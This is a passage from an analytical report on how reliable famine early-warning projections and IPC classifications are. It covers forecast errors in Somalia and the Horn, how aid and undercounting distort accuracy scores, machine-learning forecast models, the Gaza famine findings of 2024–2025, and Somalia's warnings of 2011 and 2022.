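Analysts missed a smaller share of transitions where crises were frequent. In northern South Sudan, which had the most transitions, they missed fewer than 20%, while in parts of northern Somalia they missed the only one. Krishnamurthy Reddiar suggests that analysts learn the local triggers from repeated crises, and that their attention lapses elsewhere. If so, the forecasts are weakest where aid agencies are also least prepared.

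### Why milder assessments follow many Emergency projections

In Somalia, both systems were most accurate when they projected Phase 2. When they projected Phase 3 or 4, fewer than half of the later assessments matched. After a projection of Emergency (Phase 4), a milder assessment was more common than a matching one. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*, a plain-language account of the Somalia study, stresses that more than 90% of the errors were off by a single phase. An error of that size can still determine whether a trigger releases money.

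The pattern has three main explanations. Aid may have prevented the emergencies, analysts may have leaned towards the worse phase on purpose, or they may have been wrong.

Unbiased errors can produce most of the pattern at Phase 4. Suppose 300 areas end a season in Phase 3 and 50 end it in Phase 4 (Emergency), and forecasters get 70% of each group right, put 15% a phase too high and put 15% a phase too low. They would then project Emergency for 35 of the 50 areas that reached it and for 45 of the 300 that stopped at Phase 3, so only 35 of the 80 Emergency projections, or 44%, would come true. There are so many more Phase 3 areas that even the small share projected too high outnumbers the correct Emergency projections. For the same reason, when projections of the mildest phases are wrong, they should mostly be too low, and in Somalia they were.

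But errors of this kind would make projections too high about as often as too low, except at the ends of the scale. In Somalia, FEWS NET's projections were too high in 26.6% of cases and too low in 11.6%, while the IPC's were too high in 22.0% and too low in 13.6%. Something else raised both sets of projections, and it raised FEWS NET's more than the IPC's.

Part of that push was also systematic error, in which analysts overestimated how bad conditions would be. Seyffer and colleagues found the largest errors near the end of the 2017 and 2021–2023 droughts or just after them, when analysts expected the damage to last longer than it did. Bertetti and colleagues found that FEWS NET's accuracy fell most steeply in the projections of summer 2020. Analysts had overestimated the effect of Covid-19 and projected Emergency in parts of Yemen and Sudan where it did not occur.

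Seyffer and colleagues think deliberate caution explains much of the rest, since missing a crisis is worse than raising a false alarm. Krishnamurthy Reddiar similarly suggests that analysts assessing conflict zones may be extremely cautious because they don't know how fighting will affect food. Neither study has direct evidence of what analysts intended. FEWS NET's method calls for the most likely scenario, so if its analysts do add a margin of safety, donors can't tell from the published method how large it is.

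Comparing the two systems partly tests whether aid explains why projections were higher than later assessments. FEWS NET and the IPC gave Somalia almost the same average phase in their current assessments, 2.26 and 2.28, but FEWS NET's projections averaged 2.43 and the IPC's averaged 2.30. Aid that improved conditions would have lowered both systems' later assessments, so it can't easily explain why the gap was larger for FEWS NET. The difference more likely comes from how the two groups forecast, whether through caution or error. Aid could still contribute if the IPC's analysts assumed more of it in their projections than FEWS NET's did.

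A wider study of the IPC's accuracy, which the partnership commissioned in 2022, supports the same conclusion. EDGE Lab (2024), the research group of one of the researchers, summarises the results. The researchers found no evidence that the IPC's projections were systematically too high or too low compared with later assessments. Like the Somalia study, the full report, *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses*, tests consistency. Errors could balance out across many countries even if projections tended to be too high in Somalia, or were too high at severe phases and too low at mild ones.

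Whether successful aid explains the errors is harder to settle. Seyffer and colleagues consider a substantial effect unlikely, because few programmes in Somalia were releasing aid early on the basis of a forecast. Such programmes made up only 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2025, according to Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*. But Seyffer and colleagues' argument leaves out ordinary food aid, which also responds to warnings. FEWS NET credits its drought warnings with helping to motivate more than $1.8 billion of US aid in the eastern Horn, which includes Somalia. Backer and Billing also found that variation in humanitarian response appeared to be connected to the pattern of errors across the 25 countries they studied.

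And some of the projections that look too high may have been right, if the later assessments undercounted hunger.

### The map symbol for aid

FEWS NET's data include an estimate of the effect of humanitarian aid, which bears directly on this dispute. Since 2012 its maps have carried an exclamation mark on areas that would probably be in a worse phase without aid. An accompanying figure, HA0, shows how many phases worse. An area marked "2!" with an HA0 of 1 is in Phase 2, and analysts think it would be in Phase 3 without aid.

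Krishnamurthy Reddiar used this figure, adding HA0 to the phase wherever the exclamation mark appeared, so that a projection of Phase 3 followed by "2!" counted as a hit. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to scoring forecasts against the outcome that would have occurred without assistance. Bertetti and colleagues and Seyffer and colleagues describe no such correction, and both compared the phases as published.

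After the study made this correction, projections that were too severe still made up 37% of all errors in the Horn, and they clustered in South Sudan, parts of Sudan and Somalia. If aid explained nearly all the false alarms, the correction should have removed most of them. This counts against aid as the whole explanation, though not decisively, because HA0 is itself the analysts' judgement of something nobody observed. If an analyst underestimates the effect of aid, a successful warning still counts as a false alarm.

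Correcting outcomes for aid can also create errors, because FEWS NET's analysts already take planned aid into account when they build a scenario. Suppose they correctly expect that a district will stay in Phase 2 because food deliveries are on the way. It does, and the map shows "2!". If evaluators raise the outcome to Phase 3 but leave the projection at Phase 2, they score a correct forecast as a missed crisis. They need to compare either two phases with aid or two phases without it.

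This may help explain why studies disagree about the direction of errors. In Krishnamurthy Reddiar's study, 63% of errors were projections that were not severe enough, while Backer and Billing and the Somalia study both found that projections tended to be too severe. Raising the assessed phase in aided areas would shift errors towards projections that were not severe enough. Geography may also matter, because missed crises were most common in Kenya and in northern, central and eastern Ethiopia, where Somalia's pattern need not apply. Rescoring the Horn data with and without HA0 would show how much of the disagreement is due to the correction.

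### Where the errors came from

Krishnamurthy Reddiar also read FEWS NET's reports to find out what had gone wrong. Inaccurate drought projections were associated with 79% of the errors, conflict and unrest with 13%, floods with 4%, food prices with 3% and pests with 1%. FEWS NET was more accurate in seasons when the regional rainfall outlook was more skilful, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation between accuracy and the number of conflict events was −0.33. The journal version, *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020), concludes that uncertainty about the weather mattered twice as much as conflict, which fits the squared correlations of 24% and 11%.

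The result should not be read too literally, because neighbouring areas share weather and wars, so the data contain fewer independent cases than they appear to, and because drought can itself contribute to conflict and high prices. Bertetti and colleagues, whose data begin in 2016, put more weight on conflict and attribute most of the consistently low accuracy in South Sudan to it. Better rainfall forecasts would probably help, but mostly where fighting isn't the main threat.

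### A phase without a probability

Famine projections can hide the uncertainty in the rainfall outlooks behind them. These outlooks divide past seasons into wet, middling and dry thirds and give the probability that the coming season will fall into each. According to Krishnamurthy Reddiar, those probabilities range only from 33% to 45%. FEWS NET's analysts then base their scenario on the most likely third. Even if the probabilities are accurate, a third with a 45% chance will be the wrong choice 55% of the time. Donors can't see this uncertainty on a map that shows the projection as a single phase.

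Evaluators can't check a projection of "Phase 4" (Emergency) for calibration, because it states no probability. They can calculate how often Emergency followed a projection of Emergency. In Somalia it did so less than half the time, but the projections could still have been sound. If the chances were 40% for Phase 4, 35% for Phase 3 and 25% for Phase 2, Phase 4 would be the most likely outcome and would still fail to occur in most cases.

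A donor could use the historical hit rate as a rough probability of an Emergency, but that probability would already include the effect of whatever aid usually follows such a warning.

Some newer systems publish probabilities. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes an automated system that estimates each week, for 43 countries, the probability of Phase 3 or worse, Phase 4 or worse, and Phase 5, each 90 days ahead. The system archives every forecast with a timestamp so anyone can later check it against the IPC's findings. Calibration is so far only a design goal. The system gave its top alert for all four past crises on which Pedersen tested it, but a test that includes only crises can't reveal false alarms, and Pedersen presents it as a sanity check, not as evidence of performance. Evaluators can test calibration properly once the archived forecasts come due, though again only against outcomes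 that include the effects of aid.

### Machine-learning models tested on past data

Researchers have also trained models to predict food crises directly from data such as rainfall, prices and reports of violence. In 2019 Erin Lentz and colleagues trained one on household surveys in Malawi and used it to predict the results of a later survey. Seyffer and colleagues describe the model as faster than the consensus process and, in some cases, more accurate. It predicted the surveys' measures of diet and coping, so its test did not depend on the IPC analysts' judgement.

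Most later models predict the official phases instead. *Predicting Food Crises* (Bo Pieter Johannes Andrée and colleagues at the World Bank, 2020) found that statistical forecasts of these phases compared well with the experts' outlooks, particularly at longer horizons. *Predicting food crises using news streams* (Ananth Balashankar and two colleagues, 2023) found that models using data from millions of news articles predicted crises better than models without news, up to 12 months ahead in 21 countries. *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2024) found that its model was about as good as FEWS NET in areas of herding or mixed herding and crop farming, but poor in areas of crop farming alone.

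According to an account on PreventionWeb, a news-based model piloted in 37 countries had "46% higher accuracy compared to existing systems". Bertetti and colleagues count exact matches with the assessed phase, and FEWS NET scores 78% on that measure. A score 46% higher would be 114%, so the PreventionWeb figure must use another measure or a weaker baseline. Readers can't compare it with the scores above without knowing which.

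How researchers split their data matters as much as which measure they use. A district's phase rarely changes from one month to the next. If researchers pick test months at random, a model may see the district's phase for March and May in training and then score well on April by inferring it from those two months. Time-ordered testing prevents this by training the model only on data from before a certain date and having it predict what came after, as it would in real use.

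Machefer and colleagues provide the most thorough test of this kind. They assembled monthly data for 80 countries from 2007 to 2024, with phases from both FEWS NET and the IPC. They trained models on all the data before a four-month window, tested them on that window, then moved the window forward and repeated the process. They chose each model's settings using only data from before the window. However, they filled gaps in the price data using the whole series, so some estimated prices may reflect later ones. They expect this leak to have only a minor effect.

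The models worked reasonably well for one target, whether an area would be in Phase 3 or worse. They did not work for predicting Phase 4 or worse, or deterioration into crisis, which are the outcomes that matter most for famine warning. Such cases made up less than 5% of the data in half of the test windows, too few for the models to learn from.

For Phase 3 or worse, the best model beat the no-change baseline on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. In areas whose status changed at some point, the model scored 0.16 against IPC phases and 0.14 against FEWS NET phases. The comparison with the baseline favours the model, as Machefer and colleagues acknowledge, because the no-change rule always gives a probability of 0 or 1 and receives the maximum penalty when it is wrong.

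Suppose a rule that always predicts no change with certainty is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20. A forecaster who knows nothing more but gives an 80% chance of no change scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. In this example, the whole improvement comes from admitting uncertainty. A no-change rule that also gave probabilities would be a fairer baseline, as would the analysts' own projections.

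Testing only the areas that changed status also helps the models, and researchers can identify those areas only by looking back over the whole period. When they included all areas, the best model still beat the baseline significantly for both sets of phases, but the second-best model no longer did for FEWS NET's phases.

Scores also rise with the frequency of crises. Machefer and colleagues use a measure that summarizes precision across all levels of recall. On this measure, a model without skill scores about the share of cases that are crises. In Afghanistan, their model scored 0.963 on IPC phases, but 91% of those cases were crises, so guessing would have scored about 0.91. It scored 0.404 on FEWS NET's phases, which go back to calmer years. Only 29% of those cases were crises, so guessing would have scored about 0.29. Most of the 0.963 therefore reflects how common crises were in the IPC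 data, much as high plain accuracy can reflect how many areas were stable.

### What a model learns from outcomes that include aid

A model trained on assessed phases estimates the risk of crisis given the aid that similar places have usually received. If severe droughts tend to bring large food deliveries, the data will contain many severe droughts with mild outcomes, and the model will underestimate the danger of drought. None of the 20 predictors that Machefer and colleagues list measures aid, so a model that uses only these cannot distinguish a district that coped on its own from one that donors rescued. The last assessed phase, which is the strongest predictor in many models, also reflects the effects of aid.

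Time-ordered testing can't detect this problem while donors keep behaving as before, because aid affects the test outcomes in the same way as the training outcomes. The model is accurate when aid arrives as usual, but its forecasts become too optimistic when aid falls, which is when donors most need to know where to send what remains.

Adding HA0 to the training phases would partly solve the problem, but it would also build the analysts' guesses about aid into the model. Researchers could also include past and planned deliveries as predictors. But since aid goes to the worst places first, the model's estimates might make aid appear to cause crises, and correcting for that requires the assumptions described in the previous section.

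Machefer and colleagues distinguish prediction from cause for shocks but not for aid. They used doubly robust estimates to compare unusually bad months with other months in the same place. The price level was the model's strongest predictor, but they found no detectable effect of it on the chance of crisis three months later. Conflict events ranked lowest as predictors, yet a surge in them raised that chance by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict database. A donor who relied on the model's strongest predictors to decide which problems to tackle would therefore choose badly. The estimates are fragile because, for IPC phases, an unrecorded factor linked to both the shock and the crisis by a risk ratio of only 1.2 to 1.4 could fully account for them. They also measure only the effects of shocks that remained after aid had reduced the harm.

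*Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026) recommends using such models selectively and with expert oversight. Analysts can at least check whether the aid being delivered when a model's training data were collected is still arriving. The data that Machefer and colleagues used end in May 2024, before the US funding cuts of 2025, so their tests do not show how the models perform after a collapse in aid.

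## How reliable the official classifications are

Scoring a projection against the later assessment makes sense only if that assessment is roughly right. Nobody can check that directly, but researchers can compare assessments with the surveys they are based on.

### One district, several answers

A working group usually starts from a household survey. Families report how often they ate different kinds of food, whether anyone went a whole day and night without eating, and whether they cut meals or sold belongings to cope. The IPC's reference table converts each set of answers, or indicator, into phases, so each indicator gives its own estimate of the share of people in Phase 3 or worse.

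These estimates often conflict. In an older study by FANTA, a US-funded nutrition project, pairs of indicators agreed 42.7% of the time, and adjusting the cut-offs could raise that only to 61.4%. This is partly because each indicator can mislead. For example, a family may look secure because it reports no sales, when it has nothing left to sell. Families who are fasting by choice may also look hungry.

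*Inside the black box*, a study of 1,849 assessments in 15 countries, found that working groups nearly always stayed within the IPC's guidance, but that the guidance allows a wide range of results from the same data. Groups in different places weighted the indicators differently, and there was some evidence that the weights also changed over time within the same place. A projection can therefore differ from the later classification even if conditions turned out as forecast, because the analysts read the next survey differently.

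### Too many areas just below the line

In 21 interviews with donors, analysts and IPC staff, a common worry was that IPC working groups overstate the number of people in crisis. One donor pointed out that the groups have a reason to do so, since higher numbers attract money. A former group member thought the process probably produced overestimates.

The interviewers were Hope Michelson, Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis and Chungmann Kim, whom the IPC had approached in 2021 to evaluate its work, according to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*. Their main results, published in *Nature Food* in December 2025 as *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, were the opposite of what their interviewees expected.

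They first looked for signs of pressure at the 20% line between Phase 2 (Stressed) and Phase 3 (Crisis), using 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. Most working groups round the share of people in Phase 3 or worse to the nearest 5%, so an area just short of Crisis is recorded at 15%. Groups that inflated their figures to attract aid would record too many areas at 20%, while groups that understated them would record too many at 15%.

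To judge whether a step had too many areas, the team counted the areas at each 5% step and fitted a smooth curve through the counts. They refitted the curve, each time leaving out one of the steps from 15% to 30%, so that an excess at that step would not raise the curve. They then compared the actual counts with the curve.

| Share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Areas, compared with the smooth curve |
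| --- | --- |
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The shortfall at 20% is small enough to be due to chance, but the other differences are not. The number of areas missing from the three higher steps also roughly equals the surplus at 15%, as we would expect if groups had moved areas down across the line.

The test assumes that the true shares are smoothly distributed, but the data also have bumps that no phase threshold explains, at 40% in Afghanistan and at 50% in South Sudan and Yemen. The team replies that those bumps have no matching gap beside them. They also found the pile-up in assessments where groups had not rounded the figures. It did not appear when they predicted the official shares from the survey indicators alone, which makes the analysts' judgement a more likely source than the data.

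The 46% surplus is relative to the number of areas the curve predicts. If the curve predicts 100 areas at 15% and there are 146, the surplus is 46 out of 146, or 32% of the areas at that step. Phase 2 also includes areas with 10% or fewer of their people in Phase 3, and the test gives no reason to move those. The test therefore doesn't support the conclusion in the team's manuscript that 46% of locations in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or worse.

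### One hungry person in five

The pile-up accounts for little of the undercount. The team based its main estimate on the 1,849 assessments for which it had the underlying survey indicators. For each assessment, it calculated the share of people in Phase 3 or worse according to each indicator, averaged those shares with equal weights, and compared the result with the official share.

Suppose four indicators put 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a district's people in Phase 3 or worse. Their average, 25%, would put the district in Phase 3. If the working group settles on 15%, the district stays in Phase 2 and the official figure is 10 percentage points below the average.

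Across the sample, the averages implied that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, while the working groups had counted 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million is 23% of the higher figure, hence "one in five". These figures count people once for each round in which they were assessed. Undercounting was more common than overcounting in 14 of the 15 countries. The team estimates that only about 6.5% of the shortfall comes from the pile-up at the 20% line.

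They also tried a harsher standard, using whichever indicator gave the highest share. That raised the count to 488.2 million, more than double the official number. They treat this as an upper limit because one badly suited question can decide the result.

The estimate depends on the average being a fair standard of comparison, but the IPC tells its groups not to simply average the indicators. A group may know, for example, that one question gives misleading results in its country. When the team left out each indicator in turn, the official figures stayed below the average every time. This check can't detect a problem that all the indicators share, such as cut-offs that are too generous or a survey done in the worst month of the year. Surveys are also often months old when a group meets, and if food has since become cheaper or aid has arrived, the group is right to go below the survey average.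 In Afghanistan, the only country with enough data on aid, the team found weak evidence that expected food aid contributed to the lower official figures.

Official counts are low relative to the surveys, but nobody has shown how far they are below the truth. The exact share is also less certain than the direction. *Global Population of Acutely Hungry is Underestimated by ¼*, an earlier version by Lentz, Michelson and Baylis, put it at one in four. The 15 countries may not represent all 33, although areas with survey data were similar in most respects to those without, except that they had more conflict.

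### Why working groups might count low

The official figure fell further below the average when the indicators disagreed more. Baylis suggested that the groups fear being accused of exaggeration, saying in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, "When in doubt, they undercount." If so, the widespread belief that the figures are inflated may help keep them low. Fear of accusation fits the pattern, but the team could not observe the groups' closed meetings.

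Governments may also push figures down. In *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems* (Rose and Collins, 2025), people familiar with the IPC described government interference and manipulated data in northern Yemen. Earlier case studies by Daniel Maxwell and Peter Hailey listed 18 pressures on data collection and analysis, and found all 18 in South Sudan and 17 in Ethiopia.

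In its summary of the Michelson team's accuracy study, which EDGE Lab reprints, the IPC accepts that groups on average identify fewer people in crisis than the reference points suggest. It also stresses that the indicators conflict, and takes this as a sign of how important the consensus process is. The team agrees that the IPC should keep that process, but wants groups to explain in writing any large departure from the survey data.

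### A second comparison, by formula

Rose and Collins tested the IPC against a different measure, a formula called CARI from the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency. CARI scores each household, without negotiation, on what it eats now and how well it could cope with future shocks. In 1,044 areas of 11 countries, CARI put an average of 42% of people in its two worst classes, while the IPC put 29% in the equivalent phases.

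CARI figures were significantly higher than the IPC's in eight countries, including Afghanistan (70% against 38%) and Pakistan (58% against 26%). The two figures were similar in Djibouti and Guatemala. In Zimbabwe the IPC's figure was higher (26% against 17%), which a general habit of caution can't explain.

The gap was also wider where CARI found more hunger. The line that Rose and Collins fitted through the 1,044 areas implies an IPC figure of about 20% where CARI puts 20% of people in its worst classes, but about 36% where CARI puts 60% there. Random error in CARI would flatten the line in the same way, so this doesn't prove that working groups understate hunger most in the worst places. But because the gap varies, evaluators can't correct the official figures by adding a fixed amount.

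A correction would not put areas in the right order either. The two systems' rankings of areas had a correlation of 0.58 across all the countries but only 0.08 in Ethiopia, barely better than chance. A donor choosing between Ethiopian districts would send food to different places depending on which system it used.

The World Food Programme (WFP), which funded the study, attributes the gap to the IPC's "conservative consensus process", but Rose and Collins say nobody can know which system is closer to the truth. The comparison isn't fully independent, because CARI uses several of the same indicators as the working groups, often from the same WFP surveys. If those surveys overstate hunger, both this study and Michelson's would wrongly find an undercount. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison because WFP withholds its CARI results in countries where the IPC is active.

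### What an undercount does to the scores

Suppose forecasters project that a district will reach Crisis, and it does, with 24% of its people in Phase 3 or worse. The indicators conflict, and the working group estimates the share at 15%. It therefore classifies the district in Phase 2, and evaluators mark the correct projection as a false alarm.

In the invented example from the first section, forecasters made 100 projections, with 12 hits, eight false alarms, four misses and 76 correct all-clears. Suppose four areas recorded below Phase 3 were really in Crisis. The true scores depend on whether the forecasters had warned about those four.

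| | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scored against the official assessments | 60% | 75% |
| True scores, if they had warned about all four | 80% | 80% |
| True scores, if they had warned about none | 60% | 60% |

An undercount can therefore make a good forecast look wrong or a bad one look right. The latter is quite plausible. Analysts who are cautious in both the forecast and the later classification will project 15% and then record 15%, and evaluators will count a missed crisis as a correct forecast of no crisis. A group that records 15% for a district every round also makes the no-change baseline look better than it is.

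There is some evidence that this happens. The accuracy study found no systematic gap between projections and later assessments, so if the assessments are low compared with the surveys, the projections are probably low on average too. But some of Rose and Collins's interviewees said that groups sometimes agree on a higher phase for projections when they expect a shock such as a drought. In those cases an undercount would create false alarms.

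Seyffer and colleagues found that many projections of Emergency (Phase 4) in Somalia were followed by a milder assessment. The undercount does less to explain this, because Michelson's team found no undercounting of people in Phase 4 or worse.

These results also can't show how many areas evaluators have scored wrongly, because missing one hungry person in five changes an area's phase only if it takes the area below a threshold. An undercount of that size would leave a district's phase unchanged if it lowered the share of people in Phase 3 from 45% to 36%, but would change the phase if it lowered the share from 20% to 16%.

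### The evidence for famine in Gaza in March 2024

Famine classifications get more scrutiny than others, but analysts often have to make them with less data. When the IPC Famine Review Committee projected famine in northern Gaza in March 2024, fighting and restrictions on access had made normal surveys impossible. The committee listed the evidence it had for each threshold.

| Threshold | Evidence from northern Gaza | Main gap |
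| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of food | Telephone survey of 104 households, nearly 85% of them with very severe hunger | Across Gaza, only 13% of the households called completed the survey |
| Child malnutrition | Arm measurements of 1,323 children aged 6 to 23 months in February | None from Gaza Governorate, where most people in the north lived |
| Deaths | Health ministry counts, and deaths reported in the telephone survey | No way to separate deaths from hunger and disease from deaths in the war |

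The evidence on food was strong despite the small sample. With 104 households, sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, and the famine threshold is only 20%. The survey could have missed people without working telephones, but they were probably no better fed. The analysts were also cautious, placing 55% of households in Catastrophe, a smaller share than this indicator alone would give.

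The malnutrition estimate needed more steps. The committee adjusted the screening results to cover all children from six months to five years, which gave a rate of 6.8% to 9.1% in January and 12.4% to 16.5% in February. It then extended the trend to March. If the rate rose by as much again, even the lower estimate would reach 18%, above the IPC's 15% famine line for arm measurements. But the estimate assumes that children measured at shelters and vaccination sites in one governorate were typical of the whole north. The committee thought conditions in the other governorate were worse. Its report is also inconsistent, stating in one place that malnutrition had probably passed the famine threshold and in another, without qualification, that it had.

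The committee had almost no data on deaths. The health ministry had recorded 25 deaths from malnutrition and dehydration in about two weeks. The famine threshold for the roughly 300,000 people in the north would be 60 deaths a day from hunger and disease. Many deaths may have gone unrecorded, but the projection of famine was based on deaths that had not yet happened. The committee wrote that waiting for a classification after the fact was "indefensible".

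### How much food was there in April?

FEWS NET's finding of famine for April 2024 shows how much a classification can depend on one uncertain input. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Review of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) IPC-Compatible Analysis* (2024) did not endorse the finding. It disagreed with FEWS NET mainly about food, and agreed about the fighting, the collapse of services and the number of people still in the north.

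FEWS NET estimated that aid covered 59% to 63% of the calories people needed in April, up from 9% in February. It left out commercial and privately contracted deliveries, which it put at 2,405 to 4,004 tonnes, because it could not tell how much of that food reached people who couldn't pay. It also left out 940 tonnes of flour and other supplies that WFP sent to bakeries, because the bakeries sold their bread.

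The committee counted the bakery supplies and assumed more calories per kilogram for some of the aid, which raised the estimate to 75% of the food people needed. Adding the commercial food raised it to between 109% and 157%. Estimates for the same month therefore ranged from little more than half of what people needed to about one and a half times what they needed.

The committee did not claim that people were eating that much. Prices were very high, travel was dangerous, and nobody had a consistent record of prices. The committee objected that FEWS NET had in effect assumed nobody in need could get any of the commercial food, when some people surely could. It thought analysts should first add up all the food and then work out who could get it.

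FEWS NET's conclusions about the other two thresholds depended on the same uncertain evidence. It had no new food survey for April, so it relied on one from about two months earlier, when supplies were near their lowest. The committee thought malnutrition could have kept rising past the famine threshold or fallen as more food came in. FEWS NET also used past famines in Somalia to estimate how many deaths to expect from a given level of malnutrition. The committee thought this was unreliable, partly because far more children in Gaza had been vaccinated, so deadly infections were probably less common.

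The committee called FEWS NET's work "robust" overall but said it could not decide either way, mostly because data were lacking. There is therefore no April outcome against which to score the March projection.

The dispute continued after the committee's June review found that the available evidence did not show famine. In November 2024 the committee warned that famine was probably imminent in parts of the north. In December FEWS NET published another warning, for North Gaza Governorate, then withdrew it after the US ambassador to Israel objected that far fewer people were living there than FEWS NET had assumed. Population matters because it is the denominator for both food per person and the death rate. If a quarter as many people share the same deliveries, there is four times as much food per person. A ceasefire in January 2025 let in more aid before the committee had made any finding of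 famine.

### The famine finding of August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the committee found famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It projected that famine would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, further south, by the end of September. Surveys showed that food shortages had passed the famine threshold, and the share of children in Gaza City who were acutely malnourished, judged by arm measurements, had passed the 15% threshold in July. Nobody had a reliable rate of deaths from hunger and disease, so the committee inferred from the other evidence that deaths had passed the threshold too, and classified the famine as "with reasonable evidence". It had too little data to classify North Gaza.

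Israel's government denied that there was famine and asked the IPC to retract the report. Israeli officials said the IPC had halved the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%, relied on figures from Hamas, overlooked recent increases in aid, and had no death rate to support its conclusion. The IPC replied that it had not changed any threshold, because the 30% threshold applies when malnutrition is measured by children's weight for their height, and the 15% threshold when it is measured by the circumference of their arms.

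The record supports the IPC on the threshold, because the committee had already compared arm measurements with a separate famine line in its March 2024 report, 17 months earlier. A better criticism is that arm measurements and weight-for-height are not interchangeable. In the same report, the committee estimated that arm measurements had passed their famine line, but wrote only that weight-for-height "may have already" passed its own. A finding based on arm measurements alone is therefore less certain than one based on both.

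The objection about deaths is correct about the evidence, but it does not show that the finding was wrong, because the IPC's rules allow for an unmeasured death rate. In a letter to *The Lancet*, reported by Nutrition Insight, researchers argue that rules which depend on such data in war zones will miss famines, and that people can restrict access or manipulate the figures. They note that population data for several 20th-century famines became available only decades later. If a missing death rate ruled out a finding of famine, a government could prevent the finding by keeping surveyors out.

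The committee refused to endorse FEWS NET's finding for April 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it is biased towards finding famine. FEWS NET had no death rate then either, and the committee criticised it for leaving out commercial food, much as Israel has complained that others undercount supplies. This is evidence that the committee applies the same standards whether or not they favour a finding of famine, though it doesn't show that every judgement it made in August 2025 was right.

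A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025 and more food came in. In December the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine, although about 1.6 million people had still been in Phase 3 or worse after the ceasefire. Because conditions had changed, the December result is weak evidence of whether the August finding was correct. Evaluators also can't use it to determine whether famine reached Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis in September, as projected. They would need data from September for that.

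### When nobody measures

In other cases, there is no assessment at all. FEWS NET went offline in late January 2025, after the US government halted foreign aid, and came back around the middle of the year. The shutdown covered the date of its February outlook and left a gap in both the projections and the later assessments used to test them. During those months, nobody could compare an IPC finding with a FEWS NET analysis of the same place, as the committee had done for Gaza in 2024.

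Researchers also lost a rare chance to estimate how much aid had been reducing hunger, because FEWS NET's record has a gap in the months after the aid cuts. When aid falls suddenly, outcomes move closer to what they would be without it.

Other data have become scarcer too. The *Global Report on Food Crises*, which UN agencies and their partners publish each year, had usable data for only 47 of 65 countries in 2026. Its world total is therefore a minimum. If a country with 10 million people in Phase 3 stops reporting, the total falls by 10 million even if hunger there has not eased.

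Rose and Collins recommend using CARI where there is no IPC analysis. This would fill some of the gaps, since WFP works in 82 countries, while the IPC and its West African equivalent cover 56. But a country that switched from the IPC to CARI could appear to get much hungrier even if nobody's diet had changed. On the averages in their study, the share of people in crisis would rise from 29% to 42%. Analysts would need to run both systems together for at least one round to separate a change in hunger from a change in method.

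Evaluators usually drop a projection when no later assessment exists to score it against. This doesn't bias the evaluation if the gaps are random, but war and government obstruction can cause both hunger and missing data. The remaining projections then come disproportionately from places where surveyors could still work, so a good score on them is weak evidence that forecasts are accurate for places like northern Gaza in April 2024.

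## Somalia's famine warnings compared with what followed

The documents behind a single warning sometimes show why a projection differed from the later assessment, because analysts write down what they assumed. A score can't show this. Three well-documented warnings for Somalia had different outcomes. In 2011 little aid came in time, and famine followed. In 2022 aid increased, and the IPC found no famine. In 2026 the warning depended on flooding that did not come.

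### 2011: famine after 11 months of warnings

In July 2011 the United Nations began to declare famine in parts of southern Somalia, based on analysis by FEWS NET and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), which the UN's food and agriculture agency managed. Both had been giving warnings for 11 months and had specifically warned of famine in March, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (Hillbruner and Moloney, 2012). In *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, Seal and Bailey (2013) agree that the risk was clear and conclude that nobody acted in time to prevent the famine.

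FEWS NET's March alert, which the nutrition charity ENN quotes, predicted "localised famine conditions" in southern Somalia if worst-case assumptions came true. It expected food to stay critically short until May or June even with average rains, and conditions to worsen if the rains were as poor as forecast. The rains then failed for the second season in a row.

The 2011 warnings are unusually easy to check because little aid arrived early, so the observed outcome was close to Y(0), the outcome without aid. The check was not fully independent, because the analysts who had warned of famine also supplied the evidence for declaring it. But the US Centers for Disease Control helped FSNAU's team, as Nur, Busili and colleagues acknowledge in *2011 famine in South Somalia*, and later estimates put the deaths from 2010 to 2012 at nearly 260,000.

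One correct warning can't show how good the forecasters were. People study 2011 because famine happened, so the case is evidence about recall but not about precision. Seal and Bailey name the war, and the tactics of those fighting it, as the main factor that turned a food crisis into a famine. War can keep aid out as well as cause hunger, so donors did not stay away at random, and the places aid did not reach may also have been the most likely to fall into famine. If war was the main factor, a forecast based mainly on rainfall would have been right partly by luck.

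### The projection of September 2022

Eleven years later, Somalia had been through four poor rainy seasons in a row. In August 2022 the country's IPC working group projected famine from October to December for three groups in the Bay region: rural people in Baidoa district, rural people in Burhakaba district, and people who had recently fled to camps around Baidoa town. All three were in Phase 4 (Emergency) at the time. In a review published on 5 September, the IPC's Famine Review Committee found the projection plausible and said famine conditions would probably last until at least March 2023.

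Deaths were still below the famine threshold of two per 10,000 people a day. In July surveys, the rate was 1.69 among rural residents and 1.11 among displaced people, so these rates would have had to rise by 18% and 80% to reach the threshold. Hardly any households reported the most extreme hunger. The committee gave these figures less weight than the factors making conditions worse and a comparison with the 2011 famine, when deaths rose about five months after people's wages and livestock began to lose value against food. By mid-2022, people could buy almost as little food with their wages and livestock as they could in 2011. The committee acknowledged that this decline had been more gradual and that cash aid might have softened it.

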